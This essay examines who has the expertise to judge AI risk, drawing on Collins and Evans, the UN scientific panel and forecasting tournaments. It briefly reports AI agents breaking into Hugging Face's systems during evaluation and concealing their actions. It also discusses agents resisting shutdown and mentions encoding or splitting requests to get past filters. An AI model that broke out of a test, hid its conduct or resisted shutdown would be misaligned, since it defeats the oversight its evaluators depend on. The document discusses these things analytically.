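The limit of 1,000 becquerels is a good test of these objections. A scientist can measure the caesium in a lamb, but the limit also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. It suited the emergency, and according to Nisbet officials then kept it without question. Inspectors spent two decades competently checking whether lambs exceeded it. Only around 2011 did the food regulator estimate how much radiation people would receive from eating lamb from the restricted areas. The most exposed consumers would get at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the international reference level of 1.

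In hindsight, the technical question (how large is the dose?) is easy enough to separate from the political one (how large a dose is acceptable?). The objection is strongest as a warning that people doing technical work may not notice the political choice it involves.

In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) reply that the phases are two aspects of a decision, not successive stages, and that in a democracy the political phase has priority. They accept that framing is political and leave it to citizens. Experts then formulate the problem, which means deciding which specialisms it needs. Government scientists formulated the Cumbrian problem as one about isotopes, soil and plants. If they had formulated it as one about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, they would have had to consult the farmers.

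On this view, politicians may reject expert advice but may not misrepresent it. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki declined to distribute anti-retroviral drugs and cited disputes on the internet as evidence that scientists disagreed about them, although there was a strong scientific consensus that they worked. In the political phase he was entitled to make an unpopular choice, but he avoided responsibility for it by presenting it as a scientific one.

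This meets part of Wynne's objection by giving the public the right to frame the question, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when experts reframe it. Collins and colleagues propose a panel, called "The Owls", of scientists and social scientists who understand both a technical field and how scientists reach agreement. The panel would help to identify the relevant specialisms and report how strong the consensus is, but choosing its members could be as contentious as the original question.

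### Several specialisms at once

A review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book in American Scientist (2008) objects that their scheme makes sense when one specialism is plainly relevant, but works less well when several compete. Thousands of lawsuits alleged that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, researchers who experiment on animals, chemists who compare drug structures, or statisticians who reanalyse earlier studies. All had contributory expertise in something, so the category could not help a judge decide whose evidence should count most.

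The objection matters for AI risk, which involves computing, economics, psychology, law and other fields. Collins and Evans have never offered a way to rank specialisms. In a later chapter, also titled *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2019), they write that they aim for the best decision, which may not be the right one. Finding out what was right may take half a century, but people can identify the best available experts now. Where specialisms compete, a committee can at least hear from each and exclude people with expertise in none.

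### What interactional expertise allows

Some philosophers wanted to use interactional expertise to bring more citizens into technical decisions. Collins and Evans (2015) resisted this in *Expertise Revisited I* because it would bring back the problem of extension. Their example is parents who saw signs of autism in their child soon after an MMR vaccination. The parents had a huge stake and vivid experience, but neither gave them the understanding to judge whether the vaccine was the cause.

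Interactional expertise comes from long immersion in specialists' conversation, and reading is not enough. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to his early claims to have detected gravitational waves. Specialists ignored it, but a reader outside the field could not have known this, because the paper looked like any other. Collins and Evans suggest asking whether a person can tell credible papers from discredited ones without an explanation, how long they have spent among the specialists, and whether they could pass as a specialist in a conversation limited to technical substance. Collins passed such a test after nearly a decade, though it excluded mathematical questions.

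Passing the test did not entitle Collins to decide anything. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build two four-kilometre detectors. Barish thought a 40-metre prototype had already shown the noise was low enough. Collins pointed out that the full-size detectors would run in a configuration the prototype hadn't used, which might bring new kinds of noise. Barish agreed, but said any such noise would be a routine engineering problem. Collins held his own in the argument, yet concluded that the judgement belonged to Barish, who had to act on it and answer for it. He thought interactional experts might deserve more influence if public safety were at stake, because they could draw attention to doubts that specialists had learned to discount. Their influence would affect how specialists described their uncertainty to politicians, but not what they concluded about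 the physics.

### Four people judging AI

A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has contributory expertise in nursing. On her ward, she is in much the same position as the sheep farmers. She can judge whether warnings come early enough to be useful, whether colleagues have started to ignore them, and whether the system relies on temperatures that busy staff enter hours late. Developers who don't ask her may repeat the mistake scientists made with bentonite.

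But she can't judge the system's overall accuracy from experience. Suppose her ward has 20 cases of sepsis a year. A system that misses a tenth of cases would miss two on average, and one that misses a fifth would miss four. By chance, the worse system would miss two or fewer in about one year in five, so a good year proves little, and she needs records from many wards. Whether the hospital should use the system at all, given its cost and its effect on patients' privacy, is partly a political question, and she has a say in it as an employee and a citizen.

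A sociologist who has spent years among AI researchers may have interactional expertise in their field. She can follow their arguments, tell which new papers they take seriously, and notice when a company sounds confident in public while its staff disagree. As a sociologist, she also has contributory expertise in how organisations handle bad news. But she can't judge whether an odd result comes from the model or from a fault in the code, and she shouldn't decide whether a training run is safe to continue. Her knowledge may also be narrow if she has known only one company's researchers, and once she stops talking to them it goes out of date, which in AI could happen within months.

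A machine-learning engineer who forecasts unemployment can judge which tasks a system does well, what it costs to run and perhaps what the next version will do. Suppose he correctly predicts that a system will do 30 per cent of the work of a firm's ten bookkeepers. If the amount of work stays the same, the firm will need seven. But if lower prices lead customers to buy 50 per cent more bookkeeping, it will need 10 × 1.5 × 0.7, or 10.5 bookkeepers. The engineer's expertise qualifies him to predict the 30 per cent, but not how much more bookkeeping customers will buy or whether the firm will dismiss people or find them other work.

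Labour economists study those things, though they may misjudge what AI can do. By Collins and Evans's reasoning, a good forecast needs both kinds of knowledge, and either the engineer or the economist could combine them by learning the other's language. An engineer who hasn't done so is forecasting as a citizen rather than an expert, however well he knows the system.

The hardest case for the scheme is a philosopher who writes about the goals of machines. She can judge whether an argument is coherent, such as the argument that any AI agent with a goal will resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. She can point out that this assumes the agent aims to bring about a result by any available means. An agent whose goal is to work on a task only while people permit it would have no such reason to resist. She can also ask what evidence would distinguish an agent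 that has a goal from one that merely persists. But she can't judge by reasoning alone whether a particular model resists being switched off, or whether a change in its training would stop it, because researchers have to test for that.

Collins and colleagues admit that they have not worked out how to separate the two kinds of expertise in subjects such as literary criticism, where the work is mostly discussion. Philosophy has the same problem, because if the philosopher finds a flaw in an argument that AI researchers rely on, she has contributed to the technical question without being able to train a model. AI researchers' expertise has limits too. Most of those in Field's survey did not know the term "instrumental convergence", so a researcher who dismisses the argument about switching off may understand the model far better than the philosopher does, but the argument less well.

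## The case for including scholars from outside computer science

The nurse, the sociologist and the philosopher can each judge something about AI that an engineer may miss. That alone doesn't show that companies and governments should give such people a larger part in decisions about AI risk, since including them takes time and money and may change nothing. Advocates of inclusion make three main arguments: judging AI's harms takes evidence about people and institutions, AI safety is a close-knit field with blind spots, and people who bear a risk should have a say in it. These arguments often appear together, but they call for different people in different roles.

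### Evidence about people and institutions

The argument from evidence runs as follows:

1. Much of the harm from AI depends on how people and institutions use it.
2. Tests of a model by itself don't show how people and institutions will use it.
3. Scholars in the social sciences and humanities have methods for finding out.
4. So anyone who judges AI's risks needs those scholars' help.

Accident research already gives some support to the first premise. Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, add the examples of two crashes of self-driving vehicles that companies were testing on public roads. US investigators concluded that both vehicles had suitable safety functions, but that the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Neither blaming the operators nor inspecting the safety functions would explain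 why people rarely use them.

Institutions can also make AI work better. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thousands of patients kept their sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In a district without eye clinics, the same software would mostly have detected disease that no one nearby could treat.

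The premise covers much of the danger, not all of it, and some dangers, such as correct instructions for making a pathogen, do come from the model itself. Even with pathogens, the UN panel thinks that AI is lowering the expertise a malicious group would need, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This is partly because researchers don't know enough about how hard the laboratory work is for people who have only instructions, which they can learn only by watching people try it.

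An engineer could object to the second premise by saying that there are cheaper ways to predict what people will do. Researchers can ask an LLM to play a user, or score a model's answers against a fixed list of harmful ones. According to researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, while one planned study of how people interact with AI would have cost $300,000. A company may also replace the model before a study of its users is finished.

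Researchers in explainable AI built tools that show users why a model gave its answer, assuming this would help people work with the model. When other researchers tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions. Nobody could have learned this by checking the explanations alone. An LLM simulating a user might have predicted it, but researchers would have had to compare the LLM with real users to know.

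The third premise is the weakest, because engineers can learn to run surveys or hire people who know how. But Oduro and Kneese describe methods that took other fields a long time to develop. In American housing audits, researchers and community organisations worked together to uncover discrimination against Black home buyers and tenants, and similar audits could test the software that now screens applicants. Researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to judge its accessibility and noticed subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of its results.

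These examples show that the methods can produce findings, but not how much they improve AI systems overall. Oduro and Kneese write that outcomes improve significantly when developers adopt such approaches, citing a chapter on ethical analysis, a book on racism in search engines and a book on the surveillance of truck drivers. These works help identify harms, but none compares projects that had such scholars with projects that did not. Oduro and Kneese's examples also come mainly from social science, so it remains unclear what a literary critic or a medieval historian would contribute.

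Oduro and Kneese also want governments to hire some humanities and social science experts without requiring technical knowledge. This would widen the pool of applicants. But a historian who can't follow an engineer's account of a test may have the same trouble as the scientists and farmers in Cumbria. An agency could hire such people and give them time to learn the technical material.

### What 93 researchers said about studying people

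Bo and colleagues wanted to know why researchers on AI safety and ethics so seldom study people. They surveyed 93 such researchers and interviewed 17. Thirty-two of the 93 did mainly technical work, 25 worked on governance, and ten worked on ethical or philosophical questions. The other 26 studied AI together with its users and social setting, which Bo and colleagues call sociotechnical work. Most of the researchers came from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

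In every group that Bo and colleagues compared, researchers did fewer studies of people than they thought would be valuable. This is weak evidence of demand, because people can easily say in a survey that they would like to do more of something worthwhile. In a second, more revealing set of questions, respondents read four scenarios, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction, and rated how useful various methods would be for studying each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

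For a serious harm that is already occurring, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than other methods, and technical researchers rated them an estimated 0.42 points higher. The preference was 0.33 points smaller for future harms. Under this model, technical researchers thought the two kinds of method almost equally useful for studying human extinction, with a difference of 0.09. They were therefore open to studying people, but had the most doubts about it where a harm has no victims yet. Even then, researchers can study the people whose actions would affect whether a disaster happens, such as the staff who would have to notice that an AI agent was misbehaving and stop it.

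Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a very large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of money 2.3 and difficulty in finding participants 1.8. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical ones. Fear of harming one's career averaged only 0.93, but it was a serious problem for a few people. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about better benchmark scores, planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee avoided studies with people for fear that theoretical colleagues would dismiss such research as women's work.

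Including more studies of people could also lead to what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", the superficial use of human participants to make research look valid. Suppose the company behind the hospital's chatbot asked 20 volunteers whether its discharge letters were easy to read, then advertised that it had tested the chatbot with people. That test would not show whether a family doctor would notice that a blood thinner was missing from the list. If conferences or funders made human studies compulsory, they would probably get more studies like this one. Bo and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn the methods, and funders to pay what good studies cost, before anyone requires such studies.

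The study is biased towards its own conclusion, because all the researchers who ran it do research with people and the interview volunteers were probably sympathetic to such research. Bo and colleagues infer that the divide in the whole field is wider than they measured, because sceptics were less likely to take part. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. Over 90 per cent of respondents were in North America or Europe, and few worked in industry, where much of the influential research takes place.

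### A close-knit field and its blind spots

In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that produces knowledge together and shares ideas about what counts as knowledge. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarise Ahmed's November 2023 Stanford talk on this work in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. The AI safety community has close ties to three movements. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and rationalists meet largely online to improve their reasoning.

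Ahmed and colleagues looked at four activities that hold the community together. Members write on web forums and get career advice from sympathetic organisations. One forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, so it works somewhat like a journal. Members forecast AI's progress, which gives them reasons to do safety research and helps them recruit. They do that research, often at AI companies or non-profits with effective altruist funding. They also run competitions with large prizes to interest other AI researchers.

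One argument for including scholars from other fields is that people who share training, friends, funders and moral commitments may also share mistakes and consider only a narrow set of solutions. For example, they may try to train a chatbot to write better discharge letters without asking whether the hospital should use one, a question outsiders would be more likely to raise.

One objection is that the field is wider than this. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature for *AI safety for everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical problems with existing systems, such as making them resist hostile inputs. Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy.

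Both points are compatible with what Ahmed found. The review covers a literature, while Ahmed describes a network of people and organisations, so a paper on hostile inputs can belong to the literature even if its authors have never visited the forums. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose what the term should cover, which doesn't change who gets the grants. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought that even a conference meant to bring the two sides together favoured the safety groups, because they "have money and presence". Ahmed's description shows how the community keeps itself going, but not how many safety researchers hold its ideas or which mistakes have resulted.

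Another objection is that a close-knit community can see things that everyone else overlooks. Members with a shared vocabulary can build on one another's work quickly, and Ahmed herself suggested that researchers on fairness and ethics could learn from how the safety community organises. The safety community also took the danger of AI agents with harmful goals seriously when many computer scientists thought it was science fiction. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that the conditions researchers had long warned about had all been present in a real incident that summer. The community was right early about one danger, which is good evidence that it is worth listening to, but not that it has noticed every other danger.

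### An argument from the field's own mathematics

At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Mennell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a case for inclusion on a standard argument for worrying about AI. He and Simon Zhuang had studied systems that optimise only some of the things a person cares about. Under mild assumptions, such a system eventually takes resources from everything else the person cares about, and the result can become arbitrarily bad for that person.

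Suppose a ward has 12 hours of staff time a day for three tasks: discharging patients quickly, checking their letters and explaining their medicines. Let the value of each task be the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, so that the first hour matters much more than the tenth. The total value is highest when each task gets four hours. But a scheduling program that counts only quick discharges and checked letters keeps moving time from explaining medicines to the other two tasks in equal shares.

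| Hours a day spent explaining medicines | Value the program counts | Value of all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The program's score can never rise above about 3.58, but the total value falls without limit as the time spent explaining approaches zero. Hadfield-Mennell replaced the one person who cares about three things with three groups who each care about one. In that version, patients who want explanations end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

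Audience members doubted how well this applies to real systems, because the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. On a ward, patients who don't understand their medicines may come back and fill the beds. A program scored on discharges over a whole month would then do better if it kept some time for explanations, though no more than readmissions justify. The argument also shows only that the measure should include patients' interests, which doesn't require patients or sociologists to help choose it. But somebody has to find out what those interests are, and the people who chose the incomplete measure evidently had not.

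### The critics' own blind spots

The researchers who criticise AI safety from the side of fairness and ethics have their own conferences, vocabulary and favourite texts. Applying Ahmed's method to them would probably reveal a community too. Some of their expectations have also turned out badly. Farrell and colleagues expected that LLMs would not become agents, and Kroll and colleagues advised against asking about the risks of hypothetical future inventions. People who study harm that has already happened have good evidence, but that focus can make them slow to consider future harm.

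Bo and colleagues' interviewees described prejudice on both sides. Some technical researchers thought qualitative evidence was easy to manipulate, and one interviewee suspected that the safety community thought little of traditional academic work. Another said that social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. In a 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two sides treat each other. The two sides may attack each other, ignore each other, work separately in peace or criticise each other constructively. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last.

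Blind spots are a reason to include people whose mistakes differ, whatever their discipline. A panel of ten engineers and a panel of ten ethicists who all went to the same conferences would equally need someone from the other field.

### A say for people who bear the risk

The democratic argument is that people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether others may impose it on them, and that AI imposes such risks on people who currently have no say. Advocates often conclude from these premises that bodies dealing with AI risk should include a wider range of scholars. The argument does not depend on who is more likely to be right.

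One objection to the first premise is that it covers too many people. Nearly everybody might bear some risk from AI, and drivers impose risks on pedestrians every day without asking them. At the Stanford workshop, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued for global participation, including communities in poorer countries that companies often leave out. Participants also pointed out that "current users" is a poor test of who should take part, because a technology can affect people before they have access to it. But people can have a say without having a veto or a seat on a committee. Pedestrians influence traffic law through elections, consultations and complaints, and anyone who accepts that they should have this much say has accepted the premise.

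The evidence for the second premise is fairly strong. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so those companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Customers may have a say because they can refuse to buy, but the patient at St John's Hospital had no such choice because the hospital did not tell her that a chatbot had drafted her letter.

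Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because scholars are not the people who bear the risk. A sociologist who joins a committee represents patients only if she knows what they want and reports it faithfully, and they can't dismiss her if she doesn't. Scholars can help more directly by organising ways for other people to take part.

Two projects that companies presented at the Stanford workshop show how this can work. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latin Americans living in the United States, and turned their discussions into rules for a chatbot. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, to vote on rules for a model and propose new ones. In both cases the rules differed noticeably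 from those the developers had written.

Participants in the focus groups said the process made them feel empowered, but Google DeepMind's researchers still chose the groups, wrote up the rules and could have ignored them. The workshop's audience asked whether a private company should run a democratic process, and whether advocacy groups had a better claim to speak for people. They also worried that Anthropic's project, which kept only rules with enough agreement, would favour majority opinion. This matters to a minority that needs a rule most people have never thought about.

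### Whether wider panels are more accurate

Anthropic's project also provides a small test of whether public participation improves the result. Researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the public's model showed slightly less bias on a standard test. This is mild evidence that participation helps, but the case for asking the public would have been just as strong if the two models had scored the same. Even if the public's rules had made the model worse at arithmetic, that would not have been a reason to deny citizens a say in how chatbots treat them.

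A wider panel can reach truer conclusions when its members make different mistakes. Suppose 40 computer scientists each estimate what percentage of hospitals will use chatbots for discharge letters in 2030, and that a typical individual error is 10 percentage points. Half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, perhaps the assumption that hospitals adopt whatever works. The other half comes from mistakes that are each person's own. Averaging nearly removes the individual mistakes but leaves the shared one, so the typical error of the panel's average is

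10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/40) ≈ 7.2 points

Now replace ten of them with sociologists of medicine, who are individually just as error-prone but share a different and unrelated mistake. The typical error falls to

10 × √(0.75² × (0.5 + 0.5/30) + 0.25² × (0.5 + 0.5/10)) ≈ 5.7 points

Adding more computer scientists could never achieve this, because their shared mistake alone adds about 7.1 points of error. But if the sociologists' errors were three times as large as the computer scientists', the panel's error would be about 7.7 points, higher than without them. So the gain depends on choosing newcomers who know something about the question. This is again the problem of extension, which the democratic argument can't solve because a right to be heard doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate.

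### The United Nations' panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most prominent attempt so far to assess AI with a broad group of experts. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the panel's *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with at most two members of any nationality. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, members serve for three years and must disclose potential financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In March they elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

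The panel is much more diverse by country than by discipline. Judging by the short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, at least 30 of its 40 members have made their careers in computing, data science or AI. The others include two physicists and a physician. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology, Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights in digital settings, and Leslie Teo is a former chief economist who now runs AI products. None of the biographies mentions the history or sociology of technology, or the study of accidents.

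The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, nevertheless covers far more than computing, with chapters on the economy, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. One example is Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition left out bias, privacy and environmental damage. The UN panel may include such subjects because its membership is wider, or because it was told to assess AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks.

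The panel accepts much of the argument from evidence. It holds that people should evaluate the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not the model alone. It can't yet judge whether governance measures work or how individuals' interactions with AI add up to effects on society. Social scientists would have to do much of the work on both questions, but the panel has few who could say what that work requires. It can consult outside experts informally and form working groups, which would be one way to fill the gap.

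The panel's procedure may also hide what the minority contributes. At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, Ressa said that the members had written it in about a month and a half, and that getting 40 people to agree had pulled the text towards the centre, so that it contained the minimum they could all accept. This protects readers from one member's enthusiasms, but a point that only the philosopher thinks important can disappear from a negotiated text, whereas an unusual estimate still shifts an average. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and the report states that no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell from that statement which findings the economist doubted, or why. Short signed dissents, like those in some courts' judgments, would help.

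The panel gives the public no direct say. Its members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives, and they may not recommend policies. Governments discuss its findings at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July. Bengio defended this division at the briefing, saying that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The division resembles Collins and Evans's separation of technical from political questions, and Wynne's objection also applies to it. Before the scientists had met, governments made the political choice to limit the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it could not assess autonomous weapons however many disciplines it included.

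The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans short briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The first, in September 2026, covered AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel, though made up mostly of computing experts, had therefore looked at the organisation as well as the model. An accident researcher would next ask who had noticed the missing precautions, whether they had told anyone, and whether earlier tests without incident had made the precautions seem unnecessary.

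## The case against, and the record of outside critics

If the UN's panel added an accident researcher, it would have one more opinion to reconcile, and the researcher would need time to learn how AI agents work. Opponents of wider inclusion also say that outsiders have misjudged AI before, and that scholars who work with AI companies may come to depend on those companies.

### What needs technical knowledge

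When a company tests whether its new model can help someone make a pathogen, the model may fail only because the testers wrote poor prompts. An untrained observer can't tell this from a real lack of ability. Tests of safeguards raise the same problem. If a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, an engineer will ask whether the testers tried encoding the requests or splitting them across several conversations. A committee member who has never heard of these tricks may find the figure reassuring, and if the committee votes, that member's vote counts as much as the engineer's.

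This is a good argument about what a model can do and whether a safeguard works, but judging the risk also involves other questions.

| Question about the pathogen risk | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the model give correct instructions? | Skilled testers, and biologists to check the instructions |
| Does the filter stop someone who keeps trying? | People who are good at getting round filters |
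| Could a beginner follow the instructions? | Watching beginners attempt a harmless equivalent in a laboratory |
| Would anyone notice the person buying materials? | Knowledge of suppliers and the police |
| Is the remaining risk worth taking? | A political decision |

Only the second question is mainly for computer specialists. Even the first requires a biologist, which is one reason to assign questions by expertise instead of having everyone vote on all of them.

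Forecasts of AI's benefits also depend on subjects outside machine-learning engineers' expertise, such as poverty and health systems. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its expert panel to forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

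People with technical training don't always agree on technical questions either. In Field's survey, only 27 per cent of AI experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce an AI system better at science than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more inclined to agree than academics (3.57 against 2.40 on the five-point scale).

Philosophers can find faults in an argument that would not show up in training a model. Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, found that both sides of the debate over existential risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They also found that sceptics had made their case mostly in interviews and blog posts, and had rarely worked it out in detail.

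### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The most famous outside critic of AI is Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who later argued with Collins about whether computers need bodies. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus examined programs that played games, solved problems, translated languages and recognised patterns. In each field, he found that researchers had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then made slow progress on harder ones. He compared them to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

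Dreyfus's explanation was that people don't think the way these programs worked. A chess master notices the part of the board that matters without checking every move, and a listener usually grasps an ambiguous sentence without considering its other meanings. Dreyfus thought a digital computer had to work through separate, definite facts one step at a time, so he expected it to fail wherever people rely on context.

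He was right about the methods of the time. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. Programs built from hand-written rules never became good at ordinary language. Systems that learned from examples did, which fits his view that most of what people know can't be written down as rules.

But he was wrong about digital computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions a second, the kind of counting that Dreyfus thought would not be enough. LLMs also run on digital computers, and they routinely choose the right sense of an ambiguous sentence. Dreyfus had good evidence that one approach was failing, but he extended his conclusion to every approach that used digital computers.

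### Collins and the surrender to computers

Harry Collins published *Artifictional Intelligence* in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He argued that a computer could not fully master human language until it was immersed in human society, as a child is. As a test, he proposed asking a computer to edit a passage in which the right correction depends on the context. Another test of a similar skill uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. By 2019, language models were correctly answering about 90 per cent of one standard set of these, and chatbots now edit text in context every day.

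Collins could reply that the training text comes from society and that human raters give a model something like an upbringing, but he had asked for much more than that. The success of LLMs gives more support to his side of the argument with Dreyfus, since a program without a body has learned a great deal from words alone.

The book's main warning was that people would surrender their judgement to computers that seemed more intelligent than they were, which Collins thought was the immediate danger. The chatbot users who took the presence of a link as proof of accuracy did something like this. Collins did not foresee how able computers would become. Their ability may make surrender more tempting, because a person who has checked 50 answers and found them all correct has less reason to check the next one.

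### The stochastic parrots paper

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They warned that enormous, undocumented training sets would pass on prejudice, that training used a lot of energy, and that readers would find meaning in fluent text where there was none.

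The warnings have held up well. Companies still disclose little about their training data, and many people rate a chatbot as conscious after talking with it for a few minutes. The description of these systems as programs that only stitch together familiar phrases has held up less well, since such a program could hardly have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did.

Whether Claude's proof involves meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined. If words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, a correct proof doesn't show that the model means anything by it. The paper didn't predict what LLMs would be unable to do by a particular date, but people who concluded from its title that LLMs would never manage hard reasoning were wrong.

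It is also odd to count this paper against outside critics. Bender is a computational linguist, and Gebru is a computer scientist who was then one of the leaders of Google's AI ethics team. Both worked within the study of computing and language, though they were outside the group that expected great things from larger models.

### What insiders predicted

Dreyfus was writing partly against Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and in 1985 they were nowhere near it.

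In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. He was partly right about the software, which matched or beat radiologists in some studies of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. But hospitals still employ radiologists, and many can't find enough. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. His advice depended on how hospitals work, and he knew less about hospitals than about neural networks.

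Specialists have also been too cautious. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, said that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the prize problems. Claude helped prove one of them 17 months later.

People remember these predictions because they were striking, so the predictions can't show how often either group is wrong. Measuring that requires forecasts collected in advance from many people and scored by the same rule.

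### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the two groups would converge on good estimates if they talked to each other and competed in teams for prizes, but the groups did not converge.

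By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. On four measures of AI progress, the forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Measure of AI progress | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
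| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more, which suggests that specialist knowledge helps in predicting what AI will be able to do. But the specialists were also more optimistic about green technology, which made them less accurate there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. So specialists may expect quick progress in any technology, and that expectation happened to be closer to the truth for AI.

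The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule.

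Other contests suggest the opposite about specialists. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters did poorly, and *AI Forecasting*, a later review of the results, says that AI experts, including Steinhardt, had also underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that the experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did. So it isn't clear which group is better at predicting AI.

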